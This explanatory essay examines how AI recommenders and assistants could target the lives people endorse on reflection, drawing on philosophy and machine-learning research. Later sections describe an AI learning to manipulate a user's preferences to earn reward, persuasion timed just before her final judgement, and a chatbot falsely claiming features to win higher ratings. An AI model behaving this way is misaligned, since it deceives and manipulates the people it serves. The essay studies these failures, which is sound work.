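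The drawback is that a self whose values have changed because it has learned something also gets less weight. Another of Pettigrew's characters, Giang, values seriousness in everything but wishes he valued frivolity a little more. He expects that spending time with his friend Gail would help. It would be odd to discount the future Giang for having changed in the way he hoped. A designer could give later selves more weight if the person endorses the change in advance, which is close to the idea behind Dai's two-stage proposal. But people can't always say in advance which changes they would endorse.

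A person near death can judge their whole life, but that last judgment may not be the best one to rely on. Pettigrew describes Bill, a lifelong atheist who always valued facing death without religion. On his deathbed he is terrified and wants a priest. If only his present and future values count, he should apparently call one. Parfit and James Griffin used a case like this to argue that past values also matter. Pettigrew suspects that Bill's values haven't changed and that fear is interfering with his decision, much as someone who values her health may still be tempted by a box of chocolates.

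Pettigrew contrasts Bill with Brenda, an atheist who goes to the Vatican to see the art. Michelangelo's *Pietà* moves her so deeply that she converts. A car accident on the way home leaves her dying and, like Bill, she asks for a priest. It seems much clearer that she should have one than that Bill should. Both requests come equally late in life, so timing can't explain the difference. If Pettigrew is right, the difference depends on whether each person's values have really changed, and a system that recorded only the requests would miss this.

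Weighted averages also leave open who should choose the weights. Pettigrew compares the present self to a company's chief executive, with each self eventually passing the job to the next. At thirty-five, the woman might give her future selves half the weight, and at forty-five she might think this was far too little. If the system uses the weights her present self chooses, that self still has the final say, however much weight she gives the others. The present self does have a practical advantage, because a system can ask her.

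### Adjusting to a deprived life

People sometimes stop wanting what they can't have, like the fox in Aesop's fable who decided the grapes he couldn't reach were sour. Philosophers call the resulting preferences adaptive. Imagine a woman whose family never let her go to school or take a job. She has thought about her life and says she wouldn't want any other. She gives the same answer in interviews months apart and never contradicts herself, so her preference passes most tests for endorsement.

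Pettigrew considers a choice between reducing the oppression in the world and learning to live with it. It has the same structure as Aneri's choice, and he gives a second set of figures for her that can illustrate both. Suppose someone would value a life in which she reduces the oppression at 6. She now values a life of accepting it at 2, but if she trains herself to accept it, she will value that life at 18. If her future self has a weight of w, acceptance wins when

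2(1 − w) + 18w > 6, which means w > 1/4

Giving less weight to selves with very different values makes this result less likely, but this works only if the person once wanted something better. If the woman's family taught her from early childhood that school was not for girls, all her past, present and future selves may agree that her life is fine, and then no weighting will change the answer.

Her preference might change if she knew what she was missing, so a designer could instead use the preference she would have if fully informed. But the designer would again have to decide how much she can learn about other lives before she becomes a different judge. This approach also invites condescension. Someone who loses the use of her legs and later says her life is going well has adjusted to her situation, but she also knows far more about living that way than the people who pity her. Dismissing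 her contentment as merely the result of adjusting would be insulting and quite possibly wrong.

One useful test is whether the preference persists once the missing option becomes available. If a school opens nearby, the family drops its objections and the woman still doesn't want to go, her endorsement is much more convincing than before. If she enrols within a week, her earlier answer probably reflected what she thought was possible. A designer who suspects an adaptive preference therefore has a better reason to help widen her options and ask again than to overrule her. The strict version would have trouble with this test, since enrolling is behaviour.

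### Values learned from simulated lives

Dai made his two-stage proposal after raising a worry about simulated lives. A system might try to learn someone's values by placing her in many virtual environments, with false memories of how she got there, and observing what she does. But if her values depend on what happens to her, the system would learn the values of the people it had created instead of the original person's.

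Shah suggested starting every simulation from the person as she is now and keeping her real memories, which avoids inventing a new past for her. But her values could still develop in different directions from there. Shah agreed that even her considered goals for her life might depend on which convincing moral argument she heard. Shah thought that if different experiences produce people with different values, this is a good reason to think that any search for the one true human utility function is doomed.

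That may be right about finding a single function that ranks every possible life, but a system could still learn something from the simulations. Suppose it runs 100 futures from the same starting point, and the woman values living near her sister in 95 of them but endorses the cello in only 52. The first preference seems fairly robust, while the second depends heavily on what happens to her. The system could help her find a flat near her sister and leave the cello up to her.

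Agreement between simulations is less informative when they include a narrower range of experiences. If the woman who never went to school stays at home in all 100 futures, she may well endorse her life in every one. The designer would learn more by including futures in which she gets an education, although a critic could object that the woman in those futures is no longer the same person.

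## From judgements about a life to decisions about a day

Suppose the woman endorses the cello decade from every conceivable standpoint. At ten o'clock on a Tuesday she is on the sofa, and the app has another clip ready. The system has to decide whether to play it, but her endorsement only ranks one decade against another.

We can connect the two by asking how each action changes the chances of the lives she might lead:

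value of an action = Σ P(life | action) × endorsed value of that life

The sum covers every life that might follow. If the only possibilities are the cello decade, with a value of 1, and the video decade, with a value of 0, then an action's value is the probability that the cello decade follows. If that probability is 41 per cent when the system holds the clip back and 40 per cent when it plays the clip, the system should hold the clip back.

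With three possible lives, a ranking is no longer enough to choose between actions. Suppose she ranks a decade with some cello and some videos between the other two. One action makes this mixed decade certain, and another gives her an even chance of the best decade or the worst. On a scale from 0 for the worst decade to 1 for the best, she should prefer the first action if she values the mixed decade at 0.8 and the gamble if she values it at 0.3, but both values fit the same ranking. A standard gamble could measure how much she values the mixed decade, but it would mean asking her another hard question.

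The formula also needs probabilities. To estimate how tonight's clip affects the next ten years, a system needs evidence about what happened to people who kept watching and to people who stopped, most of which is behavioural. The weaker versions can use this evidence, but the strict version excludes all of it from training. The system would then have a goal but little evidence about how to reach it, unless people's own accounts of how their lives turned out were good enough. This seems a more serious problem than losing some evidence about her tastes.

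### The value of one evening

Suppose that if she skips the videos every night, she has a 90 per cent chance of ending up with the cello decade, and if she watches them every night, she has a 10 per cent chance. Ten years contain about 3,650 evenings. If they all matter equally, one evening changes the probability by

(0.9 − 0.1) / 3,650 ≈ 0.00022

which is about a fiftieth of a percentage point.

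The system has to detect this difference by comparing two predictions. If each is typically wrong by one percentage point, and the errors are independent, the error in the comparison is about 65 times as large as the difference itself. The system would then pick the better action only 50.6 per cent of the time.

It is pessimistic to assume that the errors in the two predictions are independent. If the system overestimates how musical she is, it will do so in both predictions, and the mistake will cancel out. But even if nine-tenths of the error cancelled, the system would be right only 56 per cent of the time. An experiment wouldn't help much either. If researchers withheld one clip from half of their participants and waited ten years, they would need about 42 million people in each group for the effect to be twice its standard error.

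These figures are invented, but real measurements also suggest that small changes to a feed have effects too small to detect. Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues (2024), in *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking*, collected evidence from a workshop whose 18 participants included staff from seven large platforms. Changes to a platform's ranking, applied to every session for one to six months, typically move broad measures such as well-being by less than 0.05 standard deviations. In 2018, Facebook surveyed 100,000 people about a major ranking change and found no difference in general well-being between people who had the change and a group that had gone without it for six months. A small average effect can hide large effects on a few people, and Cunningham and colleagues warn against concluding that platforms don't affect well-being. But since the effects of months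 of changes are this hard to measure, measuring the effect of a single clip is not practical.

Researchers call this a credit-assignment problem because it is hard to work out which of many actions deserves credit for a distant result. Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that as outcomes become more distant, training tends to rely on whatever signal is plentiful. The app can record within seconds whether the woman watched the clip, but it might take ten years to find out whether she endorses how she spent the decade.

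### Choosing policies instead of single actions

The problem is much smaller if the system chooses a policy and keeps to it. The table uses the same figures, with independent errors of one percentage point in each prediction.

| Nights the policy lasts | Change in the probability of the cello decade | Chance of choosing the better policy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0002 | 51% |
| 30 | 0.007 | 68% |
| 90 | 0.02 | 92% |
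| 365 | 0.08 | More than 99.9% |

This is optimistic, since a prediction about a year of evenings is probably less accurate than one about tonight. Policies still have an advantage as long as their effects grow faster than the prediction errors do.

Mladenov, Meshi and colleagues (2019), in *Advantage Amplification in Slowly Evolving Latent-State Environments*, develop this idea for recommender systems, where they say the relevant effects can build up over 10,000 to 100,000 steps. In their main example, a system recommends either "Chocolate", which is immediately engaging, or "Kale", which is less engaging but gradually makes the user more satisfied with the system. The user's engagement with an item is, on average, her satisfaction multiplied by 8 for Chocolate or 2 for Kale. Satisfaction lies between 0 and 1 and depends on what the system has recommended so far:

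satisfaction = 1 / (1 + e^(−0.25p))

Each Kale recommendation raises p by 1 and each Chocolate recommendation lowers it by 1, with older recommendations gradually losing their influence. A long run of Chocolate takes p to −10, satisfaction to 0.08 and engagement to about 0.6, while a long run of Kale takes them to 10, 0.92 and about 1.8. Chocolate is four times as engaging as Kale at any given moment, but a system that recommends only Chocolate ends up with a third of the engagement of one that recommends only Kale.

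The system can't observe satisfaction directly, and when its estimates are noisy, it can hardly distinguish better items to recommend next from worse ones. Mladenov and colleagues had it repeat each choice three or five times in a row. In simulations, this improved results by a factor of up to almost 2, but it also makes the system react more slowly. They prove that repeating each choice k times loses at most 2kL / (1 − γ), where L is the most that the value of a recommendation can change in one step and γ is the weight the system gives to each step relative to the one before. The loss is therefore small when people change slowly.

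They also tried letting the system switch at any time, with a fictitious penalty for each switch. This helped less, and too large a penalty did more harm than good. But it lets the system switch on the occasional evening that matters a lot. If a quartet invites the woman to rehearse tonight, a system that has committed to a month of private practice should be able to change its plan.

This study used engagement as the reward, so it supports choosing policies but not any particular view about what to aim for. A designer who cares about endorsement also has reason to choose policies because people can judge them. The woman probably has no view about whether the clip at 10.04 belongs in the life she wants, but she can say whether she wants the app to stop at ten on weeknights, and she can ask for an exception after a bad day. The time limits people set in the experiment by Allcott and colleagues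 were policies of this kind.

Some single actions, such as selling the cello or accepting a job in another city, greatly change the chances of different lives. For these, the system can apply the formula directly, and asking her about the lives that might follow is well worth the time.

### How much twelve choices reveal

A system also needs to know which lives she values, and a person's choices between lives say surprisingly little about this. Information theory measures what an answer reveals in bits, where one bit is the information in a perfectly reliable answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. In the life-story experiment, a single choice matched the person's true preference about 85 per cent of the time. Such a choice carries at most

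1 + 0.85 · log₂ 0.85 + 0.15 · log₂ 0.15 ≈ 0.39 bits

A person who made all twelve choices in that experiment revealed at most 12 × 0.39 ≈ 4.7 bits. That is enough to tell apart about 25 kinds of person, since n bits can distinguish 2ⁿ possibilities.

In practice, we learn less from the choices. An answer is most informative when we can't predict it, but in an average pair about 80 per cent of people prefer the same life. This predictability reduces the information in each answer to about 0.26 bits, so twelve answers distinguish only eight or nine kinds of person.

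Brown describes how a typical recommender first narrows perhaps millions of items to about 500 and then scores each of them. Singling out one item from 500 takes about 9 bits of information, nearly twice what twelve choices can provide.

Or suppose a designer describes a decade with twenty yes-or-no facts and wants to know only which way the woman leans on each. That requires 20 bits, or at least 52 choices, which would take her almost two hours at the pace of the life-story experiment. Twenty facts also form 190 pairs. If the designer wants one more bit about each pair, such as whether living near her sister matters more if she also plays in a quartet, the woman will need at least another 487 choices and about 18 hours, and by then her answers would be very poor.

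The system has to get the rest from prior knowledge about what most people want, which preferences tend to go together and how the way people spend their evenings affects their lives over decades. If people's preferences between lives fell into 25 groups, her twelve answers might be enough to identify her group, and the system could infer her other preferences from those of other members. Nobody has shown that such groups exist. When Abdel Haq and colleagues told GPT-5.4 about people's attitudes, its predictions of their choices didn't consistently improve. A system that relies on groups will also tend to be wrong about anyone who doesn't fit one.

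Behaviour also provides information, which we can measure on the same scale. Earlier, we supposed that people who would endorse the cello decade play on 20 per cent of nights and other people play on 2 per cent. If the system starts with no idea which kind of person the woman is, watching her for a week gives it, on average, about 0.39 bits of information about which kind she is. This happens to be the same amount it could learn by asking her once.

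Each week of her behaviour gives the system more evidence without any effort from her. Successive weeks aren't independent, and if the 20 and 2 per cent figures are wrong, the system may grow confident in the wrong answer. Excluding behaviour protects against this kind of error, but the designer then loses a steady supply of evidence and has to replace it with questions or with assumptions about people in general.

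### Return visits instead of viewing time

Several designs still target something like endorsement but are more selective about which behaviour counts as evidence of it. One uses a person's decision to return to an app. In the two-selves model of Kleinberg and colleagues, only the deliberate self decides whether to open the app, so a system might learn more from return visits than from how long each visit lasts.

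Agarwal, Usunier and colleagues (2024), in *System-2 Recommenders*, build a recommender on this idea, although they allow for impulsive visits too. Each session makes another visit more likely for a while. They assume that the effect of moreish content fades quickly and the effect of valuable content fades slowly. With the rates from most of their simulations, and with time in days,

rate of visits = baseline + Σ (m · 4e^(−4t) + u · e^(−t))

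where the sum covers all past sessions, t is the time since a session, m is how moreish it was and u is how valuable it was. Suppose m and u are both 0.4. Immediately after the session, moreishness adds 1.6 to the rate and value adds 0.4. A day later, moreishness adds 0.03 and value adds 0.15. A system that sees when the woman returns, and what she watched before, can work backwards to find which videos she values and which merely hook her.

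Agarwal and colleagues prove that, with enough data and under some technical conditions, this works whenever the two effects fade at different rates. One condition is that what the user sees doesn't depend on when she has visited before. A feed that adapts to her would break this condition. In their tests on simulated users, ranking by estimated value achieved the best possible result, while ranking by a mixture of value and moreishness achieved about half as much, even when the two were only slightly opposed.

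The method needs a lot of data. One experiment used 1,024 samples of 1,000 sessions each for a single simulated user. Someone who opened an app 20 times a day would take 140 years to produce that many sessions. The paper suggests pooling data from similar users. That would help, but the system would again be learning about a kind of person instead of about her.

There is some evidence that favouring quality can reduce use at first but increase it later. Cunningham and colleagues describe a test in which YouTube demoted videos it classified as trashy or tabloid-style. Watch time was down by 0.5 per cent after three weeks, but after three months it had recovered and was higher than in a comparison group. Facebook removed some quality rules from the feeds of a random group of users. These users were more active by most measures after a month, but less active after two years.

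But people also return out of habit, and the experiment by Allcott and colleagues suggests that habits can take weeks to fade. Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge that they don't model long-term addiction, and that their method can't separate impulse from value when both fade at the same rate. Under their method, a woman who has opened the app every night for ten years, and wishes she hadn't, would look like one of the app's most satisfied users.

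Like the strict version, this design doesn't treat clicks and viewing time as evidence of what she wants. It uses them only to describe the videos. It does treat her visits to the app as evidence, since they are harder to produce by accident. But it can only learn which videos make the app worth opening. If she would endorse a life without the app, the design can't learn this from her visits until she stops making them.

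### Surveys that train a predictor

Platforms also survey people directly, and might ask whether a post was worth their time or whether they want to see more like it. Five of the seven platforms at the workshop used such surveys. Because people answer so few of them, a platform trains a model to predict how everyone else would answer, using features of the post and of the user, including past engagement. It then uses the predicted answers in its ranking.

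This design comes close to using stated preferences as the target and behaviour as evidence. Surveys also avoid a bias in engagement data. A small share of users produces most of the clicks and comments, whereas a platform can survey a random sample.

The predictions are poor, though. One platform reported a typical correlation of about 0.2 with people's real answers, so the predictions explain about 4 per cent of the variation. They may still be useful when a platform adds them up over billions of posts. In a 15-day test in 2020, Facebook included predicted answers to the "worth your time" question when ranking political content, and views of misinformation fell by 12 per cent.

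The wording of survey questions also affects the answers. Workshop participants had found large differences between asking people whether a post made them angry and asking whether it would make people angry. Nearly everyone gives a 4 or a 5 on five-point scales, and "worth your time" is an easy standard to meet. YouTube has used a scale that runs from "not good" through "good", "very good" and "extremely good" to "absolutely outstanding".

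A ban on behavioural data would remove some of the features these models use, which would probably make their predictions even worse. But these surveys ask about single posts, which are far from a whole life. Cunningham and colleagues mention surveys about a whole session as a useful step between single posts and broad measures such as well-being. For her, an occasional question about last week's evenings might be even more useful.

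### Feedback after the consequences

An answer can mislead because it comes too early. People rate an AI's advice at the end of the conversation, when they can only guess how it will turn out, and the AI can raise its rating by making them too optimistic. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, propose showing people the likely consequences first. The method works as follows:

1. A chatbot advises a user, for example on which television to buy.
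2. A separate process simulates what the user decides and what happens next.
3. An evaluator sees the simulated outcome and then rates the advice.
4. Training proceeds as in ordinary reinforcement learning from human feedback, but with these later ratings.

Even an inaccurate simulation can help, because it predicts the outcome without using what the chatbot told the user. The chatbot therefore can't get a better rating by making the outcome sound better to the user.

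During training, a language model played both the user and the evaluator. Liang and colleagues then tested the resulting chatbots on 200 people, half of whom used a chatbot trained on immediate feedback. Each participant had a requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution. The products' features were hidden, so participants had to ask the chatbot about them. Participants decided whether to buy and rated the service. Buyers then learned whether the product met their requirement, and everyone rated the service again. Buyers then chose whether to keep or return the product.

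| | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on feedback after simulated outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True value of the decision (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The true value is −1 for a product that doesn't meet the requirement, 0 for buying nothing, and up to 1 for a suitable product at the lowest price. In the first row, people were about equally happy with both chatbots until they found out what they had bought. In one test, the chatbot trained on immediate feedback claimed that two televisions had 8K resolution when neither did.

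All the training feedback in both conditions was judgements, not records of what people watched or clicked, so excluding behaviour wouldn't have prevented the problem. Asking for the judgements later, with more information, did help. The regret rate came from people's decisions to return what they had bought, and those decisions are behaviour that provides rather good evidence.

It is less clear that the method would work for a decade. A television either has 8K resolution or doesn't, and the experimenters chose that requirement in advance. But the woman's standards may change in ten years, so judging in hindsight again raises the problem of which standpoint counts. She would also be judging a simulated decade, and if the simulation leaves out how often her teacher cancels, she will endorse a plan that doesn't lead to the life she saw.

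Asking for hindsight judgements about shorter periods avoids most of these problems. The system could try a month of earlier lessons, show her how the month went and ask whether she wants another. The outcome would be real, and a month is probably too short to change her standards much. But the system would have to record what she did in that month.

### Asking people what they want recommended

Brown argues that a recommender can hardly avoid asking users what they want to see, because behaviour is ambiguous. Someone who watches a video for twelve seconds may enjoy such videos or think them a waste of time. They may be watching out of hatred, or may have stopped scrolling because their spouse was talking to them. These people would want different recommendations, but a system that records only the twelve seconds can't distinguish between them.

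A platform could survey users about what they want, let them describe it in conversation, or let them plug in a ranking service made by somebody else. *CTRL-Rec* (2025), one project on controlling recommenders in natural language, included a user study, so researchers have at least begun to try the conversational approach with real people.

The main difficulty is that people rarely use the controls they already have. Most platforms at the workshop reported that only a few per cent of users use any control other than following accounts. Defaults have a much larger effect. According to an internal Meta document that Cunningham and colleagues cite, 0.72 per cent of people hid the number of likes when they had to turn this on themselves, but 35 per cent left the number hidden when that was the default. Neither figure measures how many people would endorse hiding it. Brown points out that the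 findings about low use are about existing controls, such as a button for seeing fewer posts of some kind, and that people might be more willing to have a conversation. Workshop participants were less hopeful, because people who won't press a button may not write a sentence either.

Brown also raises a worry about asking that applies to the strict version. The BBC journalist Ellie House realised she was bisexual after Netflix kept recommending series with lesbian storylines and Spotify suggested a playlist it described as "sapphic". If these services had shown her only what she asked for, she probably wouldn't have seen those recommendations. People can't endorse an option that hasn't occurred to them, and a system that doesn't use their behaviour is less likely to suggest it.

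Brown proposes that a system use a person's behaviour to decide what to ask, then let the person answer. It might tell a user that she often watches videos popular with a certain group and ask if she would like more of them. It should also explain what it noticed. Brown imagines Farah, a progressive Muslim who sees a lot of conservative religious content and concludes that she must be behaving like a conservative. She distances herself from her family, but the system had chosen the content because of where she lives.

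This seems the best use of behaviour in these designs. It also makes questioning more efficient, because behaviour can help the system find the questions whose answers it is least sure of. For example, it could tell the woman that she watched three cello tutorials to the end this month but missed four lessons, and ask whether she would rather learn at home. She might say she likes the tutorials because they help her fall asleep.

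### Assistants that give advice

Language models that talk to people about their lives have the same problem as the video app. Anderson and colleagues describe a user who keeps asking an assistant for reassurance about a romantic interest's ambiguous messages. Each time, the assistant replies that the other person is probably busy. No single reply is wrong, but after weeks of them the user may have put off facing the truth, and rating the replies one at a time won't reveal this.

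They propose that companies offer at least one optional mode aimed at the user's long-term well-being. Users would choose whether the assistant acts as a concierge that carries out requests, a collaborator that thinks with them or a coach that challenges them. Users could overrule the assistant or change the mode at any time. To measure success, companies would ask willing users days or weeks later about regret, clarity and progress towards their goals.

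They suggest three kinds of training signal. The cheapest is to score each reply for features that psychologists link to well-being, such as helping someone tolerate uncertainty. The most expensive is to compare whole conversations by how they turned out. An option between these in cost is to train a model to predict the outcome from a partial conversation, and reward the assistant whenever the predicted outcome improves.

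Suppose the woman asks an assistant whether to give up her lessons, and the outcome is whether she endorses its help a month later. The model starts with a prediction of 0.50. It rises to 0.56 when the assistant asks why she has been missing lessons, falls to 0.53 when it tells her that everybody skips practice, and rises to 0.70 when it suggests a quartet. The assistant's rewards are +0.06, −0.03 and +0.17. If she later says that the conversation helped, it receives another 0.30, which brings the total to

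0.06 − 0.03 + 0.17 + 0.30 = 0.50

This is her final answer, which counts as 1, minus the opening prediction. The intermediate predictions cancel out, so mistakes in them don't change which way of advising her is best overall. But someone still has to collect her answer a month later. The predictor must also detect small differences between replies, so the technique speeds up learning but doesn't remove the noise.

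In response to objections, Anderson and colleagues accept that follow-up surveys are noisy and could become intrusive, but they point out that companies already train on proxies such as engagement, whose long-term effects nobody audits. They also accept that an optional mode can be paternalistic, since its name and default settings will steer people.

Well-being isn't quite the same target as endorsement. The suggested measures of well-being include the Satisfaction with Life Scale, and people sometimes endorse a life that leaves them less satisfied. Letting users choose the assistant's role narrows this gap. A person who picks the coach has endorsed being challenged, including on days when she would rather hear that everything is fine.

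*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) sets out the values and behaviour that Anthropic intends its Claude models to have, and it plays a crucial role in training them. The January 2026 version treats reliance on Claude as acceptable when the person would endorse it on reflection. For example, someone who asks for a piece of code may not want to learn how to write it, but the situation changes if she has said that she wants to improve her own skills.

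This judgement is about a policy of relying on Claude, which may concern a large part of someone's life. Claude can still use behaviour as evidence, and often has to infer what the person would endorse from what they say and do. A student who asks for finished code every evening may be saving time for work she cares about more, or avoiding the subject she enrolled to learn. Her requests could be identical in both cases, so the quickest way to find out is often to ask what she hopes to get out of the course.

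## When the AI changes what the person endorses

An assistant that asks people what they hope to get out of their evenings can also change their answers. Suppose a company rewards the assistant if a woman says, a year from now, that she endorses how she has been living. The assistant could earn that reward by helping her live the life she now prefers, or by persuading her to prefer the life she already has.

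Suppose helping her and persuading her each have a 70 per cent chance of ending with her endorsement, which is worth 1. Helping takes months of reminders and rearranged lessons, which carry a penalty of 0.20. Persuading takes a few remarks a week about how hard she works and how much she deserves a rest, which carry a penalty of 0.02.

| Action | Score in training | Chance that she gets the life she now endorses |
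|---|---|---|
| Help her play the cello | 0.70 − 0.20 = 0.50 | 70% |
| Persuade her that the videos are fine | 0.70 − 0.02 = 0.68 | 0% |

Helping her would have to succeed 88 per cent of the time to score as well as persuading her. The system can learn to manipulate her without anyone designing it to, because training reinforces whatever tends to come before a high score. Excluding her viewing history wouldn't prevent this, since the reward depends only on her considered judgement about her life. The remarks might be good advice, and a friend might say the same, but the system gets the same score whether or not the advice is good.

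### Preferences as part of the state

Ordinary reinforcement learning keeps the reward function fixed while actions change the state of the world. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, let the reward function depend on θ, the person's cognitive state, which includes her preferences, beliefs and emotions. Each action a can then change the person as well as the world s, with probabilities

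T(sₜ₊₁, θₜ₊₁ | sₜ, θₜ, aₜ)

Different versions of the person may score the same event differently. In the main example, an AI can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Bob as he is now scores each exposure at −100. Exposure turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who scores the next exposure at +100. If the AI stops, he returns to his old self. For each way of scoring, the table gives the totals over three steps, with doing nothing worth 0, and a training method that roughly matches it.

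| Whose preferences count | Similar training method | Influence Bob three times | Do nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bob's at each step | Recommenders that maximise engagement over time | −100 + 100 + 100 = 100 | 0 |
| Bob's at the start | Fitting a reward model first, then training on it over long interactions | −300 | 0 |
| Bob's at the end | Having people rate a language model's answers after reading them | 300 | 0 |

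Carroll and colleagues say that scoring a system by people's final preferences gives it "carte blanche" to influence them, because the objections of their earlier selves are ignored. Anderson and colleagues propose asking people weeks after a conversation whether it helped, which gives them time to find out how the advice worked. But this still relies on the preferences people have after the assistant has influenced them.

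Bob's initial preferences give the right answer in the table, but they can also entrench a mistake. If Bob starts out as a conspiracy theorist, the system will keep him that way and bring him back if he drifts away. Fitting a new reward model every year may not help, since he would say each year that he wants to stay as he is.

A system that follows people's initial preferences can also change them. In an example that Carroll and colleagues adapt from Parfit, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would come to hate the life. A system that follows his initial preferences encourages him to become a poet and keeps encouraging him after he is miserable. A system that treated the woman's choice of the cello decade as final could likewise keep encouraging her to continue after she became miserable.

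Another option is to use the preferences Bob would have developed without the AI. This allows him to change his mind, but it gives the AI no credit for helping him become better than he would have been without it, which is presumably why someone would want a good tutor. A designer could instead treat one version of Bob as the authority, as coherent extrapolated volition does, but would then have to justify that choice.

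We can't tell from the numbers which influence is good. Suppose the woman would dislike her first month in a quartet and love every month after that. Her scores could be the same as Bob's, but most people would think much better of an AI that encouraged her to join.

Life-level preferences make the problem harder because they require a system to look far ahead. Carroll and colleagues prove that, in a simple class of cases, a system that maximizes the sum of scores as they occur will influence a person once its horizon is long enough, provided that doing so raises the average score per step by any fixed amount. Suppose changing someone's preferences lowers the score by 100 at first and then raises it by 0.1 a day. The gains make up the loss after 1,000 days, so the system would change her preferences if it planned a decade ahead but not if it planned only a month ahead. Short horizons also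 cause problems, because the system may then choose clickbait, which gets a quick click but loses the user's trust later.

### Acting only when every version would approve

Carroll and colleagues also consider a much more cautious rule. A policy is "unambiguously desirable" if every version of the person that the AI could bring about expects it to be at least as good as doing nothing:

EU_θ(policy) ≥ EU_θ(doing nothing), for every θ

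The system then picks a policy from those that pass, making sure that no other passing policy would be better for one version and at least as good for the rest.

Suppose holding back tonight's clip is worth +5 to a version of the woman who endorses the cello and −1 to a version who endorses the videos. The rule forbids it, because it would leave one version worse off than doing nothing. Doing nothing therefore always passes, and the more versions there are, the less likely it is that any other action will. If 50 versions each had an independent 95 per cent chance of approving of a plan, all of them would approve only about 8 per cent of the time.

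The rule even gives a veto to versions of a person that would exist only if the AI manipulated them. Bob might welcome a course on judging evidence, but the system couldn't offer it if the conspiracy theorist the AI could turn him into would object.

What counts as doing nothing is also unclear for a video app, which could stop after each clip, play the next one automatically or not exist at all. Carroll and colleagues compare a system with roughly the last of these, and suggest that if no action passes, developers should ask whether to build the system. They are cautiously optimistic about finding acceptable compromises, since people manage to help each other without a theory of whose preferences count.

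### Constructive alignment

*Constructive Alignment*, by Max Kanwal and Caryn Tran, builds on this model but treats influence as normal. Teachers change what their pupils want, and so do musical instruments. Kanwal and Tran want to limit how AI systems change people without trying to prevent all change. They divide preferences into four layers, which the woman's evenings can illustrate:

- short-term wants, such as another video
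- instrumental goals, such as practising enough to join a quartet
- identity, or lasting commitments about who she is, such as being a musician
- abstract values, such as achievement or benevolence

Her choice of the cello decade probably draws on the last three. The system maximises an estimate of her well-being, but only through policies that satisfy five constraints. One of them enforces reflective endorsement by capping her dissatisfaction when she looks back, D(τ; θ_T), at ε.

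This constraint is safer than rewarding endorsement directly, because it gives the system no reason to make her more enthusiastic once her dissatisfaction is below ε. But her final preferences, θ_T, depend partly on what the system did. If helping her might leave her dissatisfied, the system can still satisfy the constraint by persuading her. So judging by her final preferences gives the system a reason to shape them, unless the other four constraints prevent it.

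Inner coherence limits conflict between her layers over time. An AI could easily satisfy this by persuading her to stop thinking of herself as a musician, because her commitments would then no longer conflict with how she spends her evenings. Kanwal and Tran would prefer to adjust her goals to serve her deeper commitments, but their formula measures only how much the layers disagree.

Epistemic integrity requires that factual errors in the beliefs behind a person's preferences don't grow, on average. This would stop a system from telling a woman that adults can't learn the cello. The system could still tell her every night, when she is tired, that she deserves a rest, because this needn't give her any false beliefs. The requirement also doesn't apply to moral disagreements.

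Empowerment under uncertainty favours keeping her options open when the system is uncertain about her preferences. That would be a reason not to persuade her to sell the cello, but Kanwal and Tran give no formula for it.

Bounded influence deals with the problem most directly. Let Δₜ be the distance at time t between her expected preferences with the system and her expected preferences under some baseline. Then

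Δ₀ + Δ₁ + ... + Δ_T ≤ B, and Δₜ ≤ δ at every step

Suppose Δ measures the change in her probability of endorsing the cello decade, B is 1 and δ is 0.3. If the system lowers that probability by 0.3 on the first day and keeps it there for ten years, the total is 0.3 × 3,650 = 1,095, far above B. If it lowers the probability by 0.3 for only the last three days, the total is 0.9, which is within B. As written, the constraint rules out a teacher's lasting influence but permits brief persuasion just before the final judgement, when persuasion is most useful to the system. A designer could reduce this problem by asking for her judgement on a date the system can't predict.

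Kanwal and Tran admit that how people would be without intervention is a poor baseline when their existing preferences reflect addiction or discrimination. If the woman's baseline is two hours a night on a feed built to hold her attention, staying close to it preserves the feed's influence on her.

The constraints would make crude persuasion harder, but they don't stop a system from shaping the person who makes the final judgement. A further safeguard would be to require that she agree to a kind of influence in advance and still endorse it afterwards. She presumably wouldn't have agreed to let an app talk her out of the cello. But this requirement would also block the changes that people sometimes benefit from but would never have agreed to.

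### How much conversations change people

The danger also depends on how easily an AI can change what people value. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) asked 53 young adults to rate how immoral certain acts were, such as a manager promoting a relative who performs badly, on a nine-point scale. Each person then discussed four of the acts with a chatbot that tried to change their rating, and four with a chatbot that avoided moral topics.

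The persuasive chatbot argued for leniency if a participant's initial rating of an act was above 5 and for strictness if it was below 5. Among the 47 people who returned two weeks later, ratings of the acts where it argued for leniency fell from 7.5 before the conversation to 7.0 straight after it and 6.8 at the follow-up. Where it argued for strictness, which it did with only 26 of these people, ratings rose from 3.2 to 4.4 and then 4.7. Neither change between the end of the conversation and the follow-up was statistically significant, so the effect lasted but may not have grown. Participants found the two chatbots about equally convincing.

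The study was small. Extreme ratings also tend to move towards the middle when people answer again, and the comparison acts are a poor check on this because their ratings started near the middle. Teng and colleagues report that further analyses ruled out this explanation.

A chatbot can shift people's stated values even when it isn't meant to persuade them. In *Deflecting the Value Compass*, Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026) had 200 Americans write advice about three real dilemmas, such as whether to take a better job in another city when one's partner wants to stay, and answer a questionnaire about their own values after each one. Before writing about the second dilemma, 150 of them talked to ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, which had instructions not to recommend anything or promote any values. The other 50 read a fixed AI-written summary of the considerations.

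Compared with the readers, people who had a conversation shifted towards personal interests and away from social ones by 0.31 to 0.43 points, on a measure built from six-point ratings. They mainly gave more weight to values such as achievement and power. By the third dilemma, which involved no AI, the difference had almost disappeared. How much people liked the AI didn't predict how far they shifted.

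If a designer asks the woman to choose between decades right after a reflective conversation, the designer might therefore record a passing effect of the conversation as her preference. Waiting a day would be an easy precaution, though it wouldn't have removed the effect Teng and colleagues found.

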